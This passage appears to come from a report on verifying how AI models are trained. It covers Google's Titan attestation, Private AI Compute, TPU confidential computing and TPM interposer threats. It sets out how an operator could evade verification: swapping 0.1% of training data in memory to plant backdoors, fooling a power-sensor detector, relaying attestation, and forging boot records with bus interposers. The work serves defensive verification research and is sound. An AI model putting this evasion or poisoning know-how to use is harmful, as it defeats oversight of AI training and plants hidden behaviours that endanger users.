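Google designs its accelerators (TPUs), the servers around them and the security chips that check those servers, and it trains its Gemini models on this hardware. It can therefore collect more evidence about a machine than a developer that buys GPU servers from other companies. Nearly all of this evidence goes to Google's own verifier, so an outsider usually learns that a machine passed but does not see the measurements.

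### Titan and the first instruction

Google's root of trust is Titan, a low-power microcontroller that it first designed in 2014 and installs in servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* explains that a Titan chip can guard a server's main processor, its BMC or a machine-learning accelerator. Titan sits between that processor and the flash memory that holds its firmware. At power-on:

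1. Titan holds the processor in reset while it tests its own memory and checks the signature on its own firmware.
2. It reads and measures the processor's firmware and checks the signature. The processor can't access the flash memory until this check succeeds.
3. It releases the processor, which starts the firmware.
4. The firmware can measure later boot stages and send the results to Titan.

Titan is a separate chip that reads the firmware before the processor runs any of it, which avoids the weakness of servers whose first code measures itself. From step 4 onwards, Google relies on each stage to measure the next one correctly, as in any measured boot.

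Titan also provides better evidence about its own firmware than the version number in an ordinary TPM quote, because its keys depend on the firmware it has loaded. Google contributed a similar feature to version 1.83 of the TPM standard.

Google gives each chip its identity in a locked, camera-monitored room at a packaging plant, with nobody inside while the process runs. An automated handler connects the new chip to another Titan chip, called a Scribe. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses, and the Scribe never receives it. The new chip derives a public key from the secret, and the Scribe signs a record of that key for Google's registry. A Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that needs power, so stealing a Scribe, which cuts its power, erases the key.

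These precautions make it hard for anyone at the plant to produce a convincing counterfeit. They don't help an outsider directly, because the list of genuine chips is in Google's registry. A verifier can check an ordinary TPM's endorsement certificate against the manufacturer's public root certificate, but it has to rely on Google to look up a Titan chip's key.

### A signed policy for every machine

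A Google machine may have several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and one for the network card. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, describes how Google checks them together. Each machine has its own policy, a signed file that lists the following for every root of trust:

- the root certificate for checking its signatures
- its unique hardware identity
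- the firmware version it should be running
- the expected measurement of each boot stage
- its location in the machine.

Google's management software generates the policy from a record of the hardware that technicians installed and a record of the software that the machine should run. It signs the policy and stores it on the machine. When either record changes, it issues a new policy and revokes the old one so that nobody can reuse it.

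Before the job scheduler assigns work to a machine, it checks the machine as follows:

1. It reads the policy from the machine, checks the signature and confirms that Google has not revoked the policy. The scheduler keeps the keys and revocation lists locally, so the check still works when other services are down.
2. It sends a nonce to each root of trust. The BMC or a similar component passes on the requests and replies, but it cannot forge a reply.
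3. It checks the signatures, hardware identities and firmware versions, then compares the measurements with the policy.
4. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials, which it needs for any significant work over the network. If not, it receives no customer jobs, and an automated repair system tries to reinstall its software.

Google checks a machine's measurements against expected values from its own record of what it meant to install, so the check can catch a machine that arrives already compromised. NVIDIA's NICo instead uses a new machine's first measurements as the standard.

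The hardware identities also let Google detect replacements that may not show up in an ordinary server's boot registers. Suppose a machine has seven roots of trust, one each for its main processor, BMC, network card and four accelerators. A technician replaces one accelerator with another of the same model without recording the repair. The new accelerator runs approved firmware and signs a valid reply, but its identity is not in the policy, so the machine fails attestation.

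Google attributes most failures to bugs in software rollouts and stops a rollout automatically when failures rise. Stopping the rollout would also protect a long training run from an automatic update that makes every server fail at once.

However, Google is checking itself. It makes the Titan chips, keeps the registry, signs the policies, runs the verifier and issues the credentials. A rogue technician would have to defeat several of these controls, but the company could sign a policy approving any software it liked.

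An auditor with an archive of the policies, nonces and signed replies for a training run could still check which machines had passed before joining and whether Google had changed any policies shortly before the run. The signed replies would support claims 1 and 2 (a genuine machine and an approved boot stack) if the auditor could confirm the keys and reference values independently of Google.

### How Private AI Compute protects TPU servers

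In November 2025, Google announced a service that applies these checks to TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes it as a way for phones to send sensitive requests to Gemini models in Google's data centres without making the data available to Google. The service's ordinary servers run in AMD's confidential virtual machines. The models run on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, which starts with Trillium, the sixth TPU generation. Google says the platform's security and privacy properties are "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, the protected area that confidential computing provides).

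The platform has four features that would matter for a training record:

- Nobody can open a shell or run arbitrary programs on a TPU server. This applies even in an emergency.
- Attestation runs from the first changeable code to the operating system and is anchored in Titan.
- A server gets credentials only if its measurements match Google's internal reference values. Servers also check each other's credentials before exchanging data over encrypted connections.
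- Google publishes the hashes of the service's application binaries in a public ledger before those binaries handle any traffic.

The phone does not check the TPU server's measurements itself. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a public review by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes the chain of trust. The phone's software contains a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore uses the private key for the front-end server only if that server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the front-end server's attestation. It also issues the tokens that the internal servers use to recognise each other.

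Anyone with a copy of a binary can hash it and check, without Google's help, whether Google published that hash in the public ledger. To confirm that a particular server ran the binary, they would also need the server's attestation evidence. Google promised that future releases would let experts inspect this evidence and confirm that it includes only binaries endorsed for the service. At the time of NCC Group's review, auditors needed Google's permission to enter its internal systems.

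### NCC Group's 100 person-days

Google hired NCC Group in spring 2025. Ten consultants worked remotely on the review, and Anderson and colleagues divide their time as follows:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Encrypted sessions and attestation between servers | 20 |
| Front-end server, address-hiding relay, transparency log and limits on outgoing connections | 44 |
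| Public report | 15 |
| Total | 100 |

The architecture review covered the hardened TPU platform, but the detailed component reviews did not. The review therefore provides some assurance about the platform's design, but little about how Google built it.

The consultants reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory. The third might let someone identify a user from the timing of requests. Google said it was working on the findings.

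For a training record, the consultants' notes on how an auditor would check the software are more useful than the formal findings. They noted several weaknesses:

- Google's instructions did not explain how to confirm that the keys used to endorse binaries were the right ones. An auditor who followed them would have accepted a binary endorsed with an attacker's key.
- The example in the instructions did not check that endorsements appeared in Rekor, the public log where they belong.
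- Some binaries might depend on configuration files that the transparency log does not track. In training, such files often contain the learning rate, the number of steps and the location of the data, so the log would have to cover them.
- To identify a set of keys, Google joined three text fields with spaces and hashed the result. If spaces are allowed within a field, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie".

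The consultants thought the last problem had little effect on this service. It could matter more in a training manifest, because two different lists of settings could have the same hash even with a sound hash function. The recorder should therefore use a format that clearly marks where each field begins and ends.

The review also shows how much an auditor can depend on the company it is auditing. The consultants did not have permission to inspect crash data, so Google showed them over a shared screen that three crashing programs left no memory dumps. They judged the rules on administrators' access to be appropriate, but did not examine how Google enforced them. They gave more than 370 permitted outgoing connections what they call a light-touch review. Those permissions guard only against accidents, since a malicious binary could ignore them.

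### "Google, as a whole organization"

Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data could reach outsiders or be processed in unexpected ways only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this dependence on Google unavoidable because the hardware that runs a model must have access to the data, and Google designs that hardware. The cryptographic methods that would remove the need for trust are far too slow for a modern AI model.

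Their judgement is reassuring about two of the three adversaries. An outside intruder would have to break through isolated servers that don't communicate with unapproved software. A rogue insider would have to subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, all of which Google manages under procedures meant to stop any one person from doing so. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, a September 2024 account of the wider design, also lists rogue insiders and external attackers as the main threats.

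These protections do not stop the operator, in this case Google, from cheating. The consultants describe how Google could have Borg Prime issue tokens to a modified front-end server that copies users' data elsewhere. In training, Google could similarly have Borg Prime approve a modified program that reads undeclared data. The other servers would accept the program because its token would be valid.

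NCC Group assessed whether the system keeps data private, not whether it produces an accurate record. Google could falsely describe how it trained Gemini without leaking any data, and it would already control the software that writes the record.

### From answering requests to training

Private AI Compute is an inference service. It uses finished models to answer requests and produces no record of how Google trained them. Some of its parts would still be useful in a training cluster:

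| Part of the service | Use in training |
|---|---|
| No shell access | Stops an engineer from logging in and changing a job after the boot measurements |
| Attestation up to the operating system | Supports claims 1 and 2 for anyone who accepts Google as the verifier |
| Published binary hashes | Identify the approved training program, if the log also covers its configuration |
| Mutual checks between servers | Keep unapproved servers out of the run |
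| Deletion of data after each session | Unsuitable, because a run has to save its checkpoints |
| Hiding users' network addresses | None |

The first row is the most valuable, because boot measurements do not show changes an administrator makes after boot. But engineers need to repair servers and investigate failures during a months-long run. Private AI Compute allows for repairs by applying looser access rules to a fresh installation before the service loads, then replacing them with stricter rules while the service is running. A training cluster could do the same and let engineers repair a failed host before it rejoins the job.

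A version for training would need a recorder to hash datasets and checkpoints, which the service does not do. It would also have to keep its evidence for later audits, whereas a phone only has to check that the server is genuine when sending a request.

Google describes encrypted connections between servers, but TPUs in a training cluster also exchange data over a specialised network that links the chips. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives the size of a pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, as 9,216 chips. A verifier would also need evidence about the links between chips, because gradients pass through them.

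### The TPU 8tx

On 9 November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two additions to Google's eighth generation of TPUs. Of the two, only the TPU 8tx has confidential computing. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google built a secure enclave into the hardware and designed the system for regulated companies and governments that want to run AI models on sensitive data.

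Google's new TPU 8tx system uses the same silicon as the existing TPU 8t, which Google designed for large-scale training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The main difference for security is the host processor. The 8t uses Google's Arm-based Axion, while the 8tx uses AMD's EPYC, which can encrypt a virtual machine's memory.

TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* relays AMD's explanation of how the protection reaches the accelerator:

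1. AMD's SEV feature creates a protected environment on the host.
2. The system checks each TPU's identity and security configuration.
3. A TPU that passes gets direct access to the protected memory.
4. Model weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU, and the hardware isolates the work while the TPU runs.

If this works as AMD describes, step 2 would link the accelerator's identity to the host that sends it work, which a firmware report from an ordinary GPU does not do. It would also prevent an administrator outside the protected environment from replacing gradients on their way back. As with NVIDIA's confidential mode, a verifier would still have to approve the software inside that environment.

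Customers cannot test any of this yet. AMD says its processors are "now powering" the hosts of the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). But Google Cloud lists the system as "Coming soon", and Bloomberg gives a launch date of 2027 (cited in Kitson, 2026, *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*). Tom's Hardware noted on 12 November that Google had not published specifications, prices or shipping dates. Three days later, TechRadar reported that important security details were also unpublished and that Google's documentation still said customers could not attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

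Even after the launch, the system will suit only some kinds of training. Google Cloud recommends it mainly for confidential inference and says it is also good for small-scale training. For large-scale pretraining, Google offers the TPU 8t, in groups of up to 9,600 chips. If a developer trained a base model on the 8t and fine-tuned it on the 8tx, the evidence would cover only the fine-tuning, as with AICert.

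The 8tx may be most useful outside Google's own data centres. According to TechRadar, Google plans to let selected customers install it in theirs. A developer making a claim about training would then own the site, and Google would vouch for the hardware, much as NVIDIA does for an H100. The company signing the evidence would be different from the company making the claim, which is not the case when Google trains Gemini. Outsiders could benefit from this only if Google published the certificates and reference values for checking the reports.

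### Measurement inside the chip package

Titan usually communicates with the processor it guards over a relatively slow connection on the circuit board. Google Cloud warns that an attacker who tampers with such a connection can avoid detection by an external root of trust. In its design, Google therefore treats the chip package as the security boundary and does not trust the circuit boards, connectors and cables outside it.

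Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that manufacturers build into a larger chip, such as a CPU, GPU or TPU. It measures the chip's firmware and configuration, signs the measurements with a key that the hardware protects, and gives the chip a unique identity. Because the measurement takes place inside the chip, a device attached to the circuit board cannot deliver the wrong firmware and hide it from Caliptra.

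Caliptra's keys follow the DICE scheme, which the H100 and NVIDIA's network cards resemble. Let *U* be a secret fixed in the chip and *f* its firmware. At start-up, code that nobody can change does the following:

1. It calculates the firmware's hash, H(f).
2. It combines this hash with the chip's secret to get a new value, *s* = KDF(*U*, H(*f*)). KDF is a key derivation function, which turns secret inputs into key material.
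3. It blocks access to *U* until the next reset and gives the firmware only *s*.
4. The firmware derives a signing key from *s*, known as the alias key.

The chip also has a permanent device key, which the manufacturer certifies. This key signs a certificate for the alias key. As Google Cloud explains, the certificate chain contains the firmware's measurement and the serial number of the root of trust, so a verifier can tell which chip signed a report and which firmware the chip was running.

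The scheme lets a manufacturer recover from a serious firmware bug. Suppose version 7 of the firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker copy the alias key. The manufacturer releases version 8, which has a different hash and so produces a different *s* and alias key. The attacker cannot calculate the new key, because version 7 never had access to *U*. The attacker can use the stolen key to sign only as version 7, which verifiers can now reject. The device key stays the same, so verifiers still recognise the chip and nobody has to replace it.

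The versions of Caliptra differ in how long their evidence is likely to remain convincing. Version 1.0 signs its reports with elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge. Version 2.1 also supports ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant algorithms in the latest TPM standard. A verifier that wants to use Caliptra evidence years after a training run therefore needs to know which version the chip contains.

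Like the firmware reports from NVIDIA's GPUs, Caliptra's measurements do not identify the program the host sends to the chip. For a TPU, the XLA compiler produces that program from the training code during the job.

### Announced support and available evidence

Google Cloud writes that Caliptra helps to secure chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but its description does not specify a TPU generation or a Caliptra version, so it does not establish that any particular TPU model contains Caliptra. For Trillium, the documented root of trust in Private AI Compute is Titan.

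Even if a manufacturer does name a model, a verifier still needs evidence that it can request and check for itself. The table compares what Google has announced with what people outside the company can obtain:

| Technology | Announced status | Evidence available outside Google | What a verifier would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan and fleet checks | In use | Google's description of the process | Signed policies and replies, and a way to check Titan identities |
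| Private AI Compute | Launched in November 2025 | Binary hashes and NCC Group's report | Attestation evidence from the TPU servers |
| TPU 8tx | Coming soon | Product descriptions | Signed reports, certificates and reference values |
| Caliptra in TPUs | Described in general terms | The open-source design | Confirmation of the model and version, and signed reports from the chip |

A developer that trains on TPUs therefore has to ask a regulator to trust the provider about the accelerators, much as one that trains on Trainium does. But Google already creates a signed policy for each machine and checks the machine before assigning it work. The developer could ask Google to give the regulator a signed list of the machines used in a run, with the policies in force and the time of each successful check. If the developer is independent of Google, this list would be useful evidence about the machines,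 though not about the data or the calculations.

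## What an administrator can change after measurement

A passed check describes a machine only at the moment of the check. A large run lasts for weeks, and administrators with root, staff who control the hypervisor, and technicians who reach servers through their BMCs have legitimate access throughout. They can affect a run in seven ways without opening a server. The table assumes that the cluster has measured boot, IMA, a job recorder and firmware reports from its devices.

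| Change | Claim that fails | Trace in the record | Effect of a confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a program or kernel in memory | 3 (approved code) | Usually none | Keeps out the host's administrators, but not those inside the protected machine |
| Altering accelerator memory or commands | 6 (correct computation) | None | The same |
| Supplying different data after the digest | 4 (stated data) | Only if the recorder hashes each record as the job reads it | Protects records in memory from the host |
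| Altering gradients between servers | 5 (origin of the checkpoint) | Usually none | Protects links inside a server; traffic between servers needs its own encryption |
| Acting through the hypervisor or BMC | Any of 2 to 6 | New firmware shows up after a restart; memory changes do not | Blocks the hypervisor from the machine's memory |
| Having another machine answer | 1 (identified machine) | None, unless the verifier knows which TPM is in which server | Little |
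| Leaving runs out | 7 (completeness) | None | None |

### Programs and kernels in memory

*TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) describes a system that uses TPM and IMA evidence to check Linux computers for cheating software before an online game starts. The adversary is a player with root on their own computer, a position close to an operator's. The system blocked four of the six attacks tested: a replaced program file, an edited IMA log, an old report and a software TPM. The other two attacks succeeded by putting new code into the memory of the running game. IMA hashes files, and these attacks changed no file, so the log gained no entry and PCR 10 kept its value.

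Changes to the kernel are more serious because the kernel writes the IMA log. An altered kernel can falsify or omit later entries, but it cannot remove those already in PCR 10. The openEuler project says its version of IMA assumes nobody has tampered with kernel memory and relies on other mechanisms to protect it.

The best defense is a measured image with no shell, remote login or debugger, which leaves an administrator no ordinary way to make such changes. Kernel lockdown adds further restrictions. According to the Linux manual's *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it denies even root direct access to kernel memory, restricts the kernel's tracing tools, and accepts only drivers and replacement kernels that have valid signatures or that IMA appraisal has approved. Gedela and Yaswanth also recommend lockdown against tampering with ordinary programs. However, the manual describes it only as protection for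 the kernel and does not list debugging of ordinary programs among the restrictions, so the image should block such debugging separately. With these measures in place, an administrator could still exploit an unpatched bug in the kernel or a driver, or load a module signed with an accepted key.

More frequent quotes help only if some software measures memory again between them. openEuler's *Dynamic Integrity Measurement (DIM)* describes a tool that does this by hashing the code of running programs, kernel modules and the kernel itself. It compares the results with a baseline and can extend them into a PCR. It can repeat the check automatically at intervals of a minute or more. DIM misses changes made and reversed between checks, and it cannot measure code with no backing file. It also reports legitimate self-modifying code as an attack.

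DIM would check the Python interpreter's code but not the training program it runs, because Python keeps the compiled program in memory as data.

A machine in confidential mode still needs a locked-down image. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many clusters use to manage containers, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as root there. Their system therefore gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it disables memory dumps. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* also notes that attestation of confidential machines focuses on boot or launch, and proposes IMA to fill the gap.

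### Accelerator memory and commands

Gu and colleagues describe how the host accesses an ordinary GPU through address windows on the PCIe bus. If an administrator uses these windows to alter weights or gradients during a training step, the GPU's firmware report does not change.

Kernel lockdown stops root from using the PCIe windows directly, but the driver still needs them, so the verifier has to know exactly which driver is running. The measured disk image is better evidence of this than NVIDIA's attestation, which a modified kernel module can pass. Even with the right driver, an administrator who can alter the training process on the host can change the commands it sends.

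Other devices in the server are also a risk. A network card with altered firmware might write to the host's memory without involving the processor. The standard protection is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach. Gedela and Yaswanth's software does not produce a report if the IOMMU is off. Training clusters deliberately leave a gap in this protection for GPUDirect RDMA, and there the verifier has to rely on the network card's firmware report.

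Confidential mode closes these routes to the host, but anyone who takes over the protected virtual machine can still reconfigure the GPU.

### Data and gradients on the way to the job

Hashing each record as the job reads it exposes a record swapped on the storage server. Someone with root on the training server can still change the record in memory after the job hashes it, and the hash will not reveal that change.

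Google Cloud's list of threats includes an insider who gains root control of a fabric router, part of the network that connects servers, and alters any unencrypted traffic. In a training run, that traffic could include gradients, which have no expected value to check them against. The checkpoint would then partly reflect the insider's changes, even if every server ran approved code on the stated data and every GPU computed correctly.

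Comparing hashes of the model weights across servers can detect some changes of this kind. In data-parallel training, every copy of the model should stay identical, so if false gradients reach only some of the servers, those servers' weights diverge from the rest and the hashes differ. But if the insider alters a gradient before the servers sum their gradients, all of them receive the same wrong sum and the hashes match.

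Authenticated encryption prevents both, because a router without the key cannot alter a message unnoticed. Google uses dedicated processors to encrypt traffic with little overhead. If a network card reads gradients directly from GPU memory, the card has to encrypt them. Encryption does not protect against an administrator on a training server, who can change a gradient before it is sent. Encryption is still needed in a confidential mode, because the software inside the protected machine has to protect whatever it sends to other servers.

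### Control from beneath the operating system

Lockdown and IMA are parts of the kernel, so they don't protect against a hypervisor that can rewrite the kernel's memory and may also control the vTPM. A confidential mode helps most against such a hypervisor because it keeps the hypervisor out of the virtual machine's memory.

A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, but whoever controls its BMC can restart it and may be able to replace firmware. Gu and colleagues also list the BMC as one way to change a GPU's settings. A restart raises the TPM's reset counter, and new firmware should change either the boot registers or the device's own report. If the BMC can also write to the host's memory, those writes change neither the boot registers nor the device's report.

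The main defense is to limit access to the BMC. On servers it designs, Google lets the BMC accept only two protocols, both of which authenticate and encrypt connections. On servers designed by other companies, it routes management traffic through its own processors. These measures keep intruders and most employees away from the BMC, but the staff who manage it still have the same powers.

### When another machine answers

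One approved server could answer every request from the verifier while other servers do the training. *simTPM* (2019) calls this kind of relay a "cuckoo attack" and credits Parno with identifying the problem.

The verifier records the TPM key of each server in advance, ideally with evidence of which server contains it, and the cluster then makes access to the training network depend on each server's boot state. Google seals its machines' credentials to a policy of allowed firmware and software versions, and Microsoft gives Azure hosts credentials sealed to specific PCR values. An unapproved server without such credentials cannot exchange gradients with the rest of the cluster.

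An administrator with root access can still copy a credential that the TPM has released. Even if the key never leaves the TPM, an approved server can forward traffic to and from a hidden server. To detect this, the verifier would need to know all of the approved server's network connections or examine the image for software that could forward the traffic.

Confidential computing has the same weakness. Its attestation certifies what code is running but not where, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud*. Their design, which they built on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX, links the report from a confidential virtual machine to a TPM quote from the physical host, so that evidence from two different machines can no longer be combined. The design assumes that the data centre's owner is a disinterested third party, which suits a tenant's claim, but it offers much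 less assurance when the developer owns the data centre.

### Runs that never enter the record

The usual proposal for exposing undeclared runs is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a developer proving that it did not carry out other training by showing that its declared work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that operators keep a registry of workloads for this purpose.

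A cluster of 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each has 8,000 × 720 = 5.76 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for 90% of them, the remaining 576,000 GPU-hours would keep 800 GPUs busy all month. Regular TPM quotes can show that the servers were switched on, but not whether their GPUs were idle. This calculation also leaves out any data centre the verifier does not know about.

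A developer can also misdescribe the runs it declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of "glue-ing", in which a developer presents pieces of different runs as consecutive parts of one run. Chained checkpoint records make this harder, because each piece has to begin with the exact checkpoint that ended the previous piece.

A sensor outside the server can check some of the hours that a developer declares as idle or as serving users. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector trained only on the declared work (idling and running a language model) flagged all 188 episodes in which training alternated with that work. It took a median of three seconds to flag an episode and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

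The result depends on a clean reference recording. The detector sets its alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 samples (90 seconds) of training to them, the detector missed every sample of one run that hid training beside inference. It raised no extra alarms and still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. An operator that can run training during the reference recording could therefore keep the detector from catching hidden training later. The experiment used a small model of 168 million parameters on a single GPU, and it did not test whether electrical current can distinguish undeclared training from declared training.

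### Swapping the data for 100 steps

Suppose an operator declares a run of 100,000 steps and secretly uses different data for 100 of them, or 0.1%. If the run takes 30 days, each step lasts about 26 seconds and the substitution takes 43 minutes. The recorder hashes the approved batches as the job reads them, and the operator then replaces them in memory before they reach the GPUs.

| Evidence | What the verifier finds |
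|---|---|
| Boot record | The approved firmware, kernel and disk image, with no restart |
| IMA log | The approved programs. A new line appears only if a program opens the replacement data as a file that the policy covers |
| Job digests | The correct hash of the declared dataset, and the correct hash of a checkpoint that other data has influenced |
| Device evidence | The same GPUs with approved firmware |
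| Compute total | The declared number of steps |

All the evidence is genuine, but claim 4 is false. The checkpoint's hash does not help because nobody knows the correct value to compare it with. Tan and colleagues would add a checksum of the training log. The log might show an odd jump in the model's error, but the operator's software writes it.

The job digests would expose the swap if the operator made it on a storage server. More frequent quotes would not help in either case, since they would repeat the same register values. In confidential mode, a host administrator could not reach the batches in memory. The operator would need a way into the protected machine, such as a login or a hidden option in the training program, which a reviewer of the image might find.

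*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that control of 0.1% of the training data was enough to plant specific behaviours in a model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% taught the model to run an attacker's command when it met a certain kind of file path. They then trained the models further on clean data to act as agents. With the trigger present, the largest model, with four billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It scored about the same as an unpoisoned model on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3%), so ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning.

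The absolute amount of poisoned data may matter more than its percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger. If each step of the example run uses four million tokens, 100 steps could hold roughly 950 times that amount.

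Both groups scattered the poison at random in these experiments, whereas the operator here concentrates it in 100 steps. Souly and colleagues also tried short, dense bursts of poison on a partly trained model. The attack still worked, but it needed more poisoned samples when each batch held many of them, and later training on clean data gradually weakened it. A burst early in the run might therefore have less effect than the same amount of poison scattered at random. A verifier cannot rely on this, because the operator chooses which steps to change.

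The verifier needs evidence about individual steps to catch the swap. Liu and Sharma's system commits to the data and the weights at every update, so the verifier can repeat randomly chosen steps and check its results against those commitments.

### Why the controls bind employees more than employers

An employee acting alone would find the same swap much harder. The image has no login, and the employee does not hold the key that signs kernel modules. Booting a different image would change PCR 4, and the server would lose its credentials for the training network. Dual control covers the remaining routes. At Google, a request for access to a production service can require a justification and another person's approval, and Google requires this approval for its foundational services even in an emergency. Two employees could still conspire, or one could deceive the other, but in either case they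 would leave a record of the request.

All of these obstacles depend on somebody else in the organisation refusing to cooperate. When the organisation itself decides to cheat, the people in the right-hand column all work for it:

| Control | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Image without a shell or debugger | The team that builds the image |
| Signed modules and kernel lockdown | The holder of the signing key, and whoever chooses the kernel's settings |
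| Dual control | Any two people with the same instructions |
| Sealed network credentials | Whoever writes the boot policy |
| Frequent quotes | Whoever runs the verifier and maintains its list of approved values |

NCC Group reached a similar conclusion about Google's Private AI Compute, where only a decision by the whole company could defeat the protections.

An outside verifier with its own reference values would notice if the operator later switched to a weaker image. The operator can avoid detection by putting the weakness in the image before the verifier approves it. For example, a setting that lets the data loader fetch batches from a second address may look like a routine feature, and the PCR values would match the reference values throughout the run.

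Outsiders, rather than the operator, could build the image from reviewed source code, hold the keys for signing modules and boot policies, and run the verifier. To cheat, the operator would then have to hide a weakness from the reviewers, exploit a bug they had missed, or physically tamper with the servers. This arrangement would delay urgent kernel patches, and few companies would accept that without a legal requirement.

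## What someone with physical access can forge

Even if outsiders build the system image, hold the signing keys and run the verifier, the operator's staff can usually open the servers because the operator owns the building. Google Cloud points out that technicians and contractors have a legitimate reason to open them for repairs. A discrete TPM protects its keys well, but every measurement reaches it over wires on a circuit board, and anyone who controls those wires can change the measurements.

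During a debate among Linux developers, Gunthorpe wrote in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security* (2018) that for PCRs the TPM "was never supposed to prevent physical attacks". Its hardware guarantee protected only against the theft of its private keys. A TPM whose keys have not been stolen can therefore still validly sign a false boot record.

The most detailed public analysis of this weakness is the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*, a draft dated May 2026. The group says public review ran from 4 June to 3 August and now lists the guidance as last updated on 10 November 2026, so details may have changed since the draft.

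### The exposed bus

An interposer is a device placed on the connection between two chips, where it can read, drop, change or add messages. *TPM Genie* (Firmware Security, 2018) describes an early interposer that could alter measurements on their way to the TPM. Someone can install such a device in a couple of seconds, according to *TPM Security* in the Linux kernel documentation.

Data-centre servers are hard to protect because their parts sit on separate, replaceable modules. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TCG Work Group formed to overcome malicious attacks against data centers* says this design makes it difficult to bond a processor permanently to its TPM. A conference talk, OSFC's *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, puts the cost of the equipment for an interposer attack at less than $30, so an operator could equip all 1,000 servers of the earlier example cluster for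 under $30,000.

An operator may need to alter only one server. If 1,000 servers divide the training data equally, each handles 0.1% of it. The operator could run an unapproved kernel on one server, hide it with a false boot record, and replace that server's share of the data throughout the run. The poisoning experiments described earlier used the same proportion, also scattered through training. Inspection would be a weak deterrent, since opening 50 servers at random has a 5% chance of finding the altered one.

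An attacker may not have to open the server. On some mainboards, a programmable chip already sits between the processor and the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group warns that someone who takes control of that chip over the network might be able to use it as an interposer.

### False records and spoiled records

Suppose a server starts an altered kernel with hash *m*, and the firmware correctly sends *m* to the TPM. An interposer replaces *m* with the approved kernel's hash. The register then holds the expected value, the operator supplies a matching event log, and the TPM signs a quote that passes every check. The TPM would also release any credential sealed to the approved boot state.

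Adding a measurement without removing one is far less useful to an attacker, because the extra value permanently stops the register from matching its expected value. A malicious technician could do this to get a server excluded from a run, but not to hide a kernel.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Effect on an unprotected server | What exposes it under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered early firmware | Makes the processor start modified or outdated firmware | False clean record, if that firmware reports approved hashes | A hash held inside the processor package |
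| Suppressed measurements | Drops true measurements and substitutes approved ones | False clean record | A failed integrity check in the session |
| Injected measurements | Adds measurements of its own | Spoiled record | The wrong final value |
| Redirection | Diverts true measurements to another TPM and gives the genuine one approved values | False clean record | The TPM's identity in the processor's certificate |
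| Unexpected reset | Restarts the TPM alone, then sends it approved values | False clean record | A missing checkpoint in the TPM |

An attacker can also start redirecting measurements partway through the boot. The attacker lets the genuine TPM receive the bootloader's measurement, diverts the kernel's measurement, and then reconnects the genuine TPM. Each piece of boot software must therefore check that it is using the same TPM as the previous piece did.

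The TPM's reset counter partly protects against an unexpected reset. If the reset happens after the verifier's first quote, the next quote will contain a higher count. A reset before the first quote looks like part of an ordinary start-up.

### Why encrypting the bus is not enough

An encrypted session between the processor and the TPM would stop an interposer from changing messages unnoticed, but it would not protect against an attacker who can alter the firmware that sets up the session. Such an attacker may also control the connection from which the processor loads its firmware. Altered firmware could open a valid session and send false hashes through it. Giving the early firmware a fixed secret would not help, because an altered version could use the same secret.

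Processors have features, such as Intel's Boot Guard, that check the signature on the first code they run. The Trusted Computing Group does not rely on them, because correctly signed firmware can still contain bugs and an attacker may be able to load an old version. Enabling these features also permanently writes a key into the processor, which limits how the processor can be reused.

The guidance therefore requires a root of trust inside the processor package, where an interposer on the circuit board cannot reach it. This root of trust hashes the platform firmware before the firmware runs. It must hold evidence of at least all the firmware and settings that the processor needs to communicate with the TPM, because a session cannot protect measurements made before it exists.

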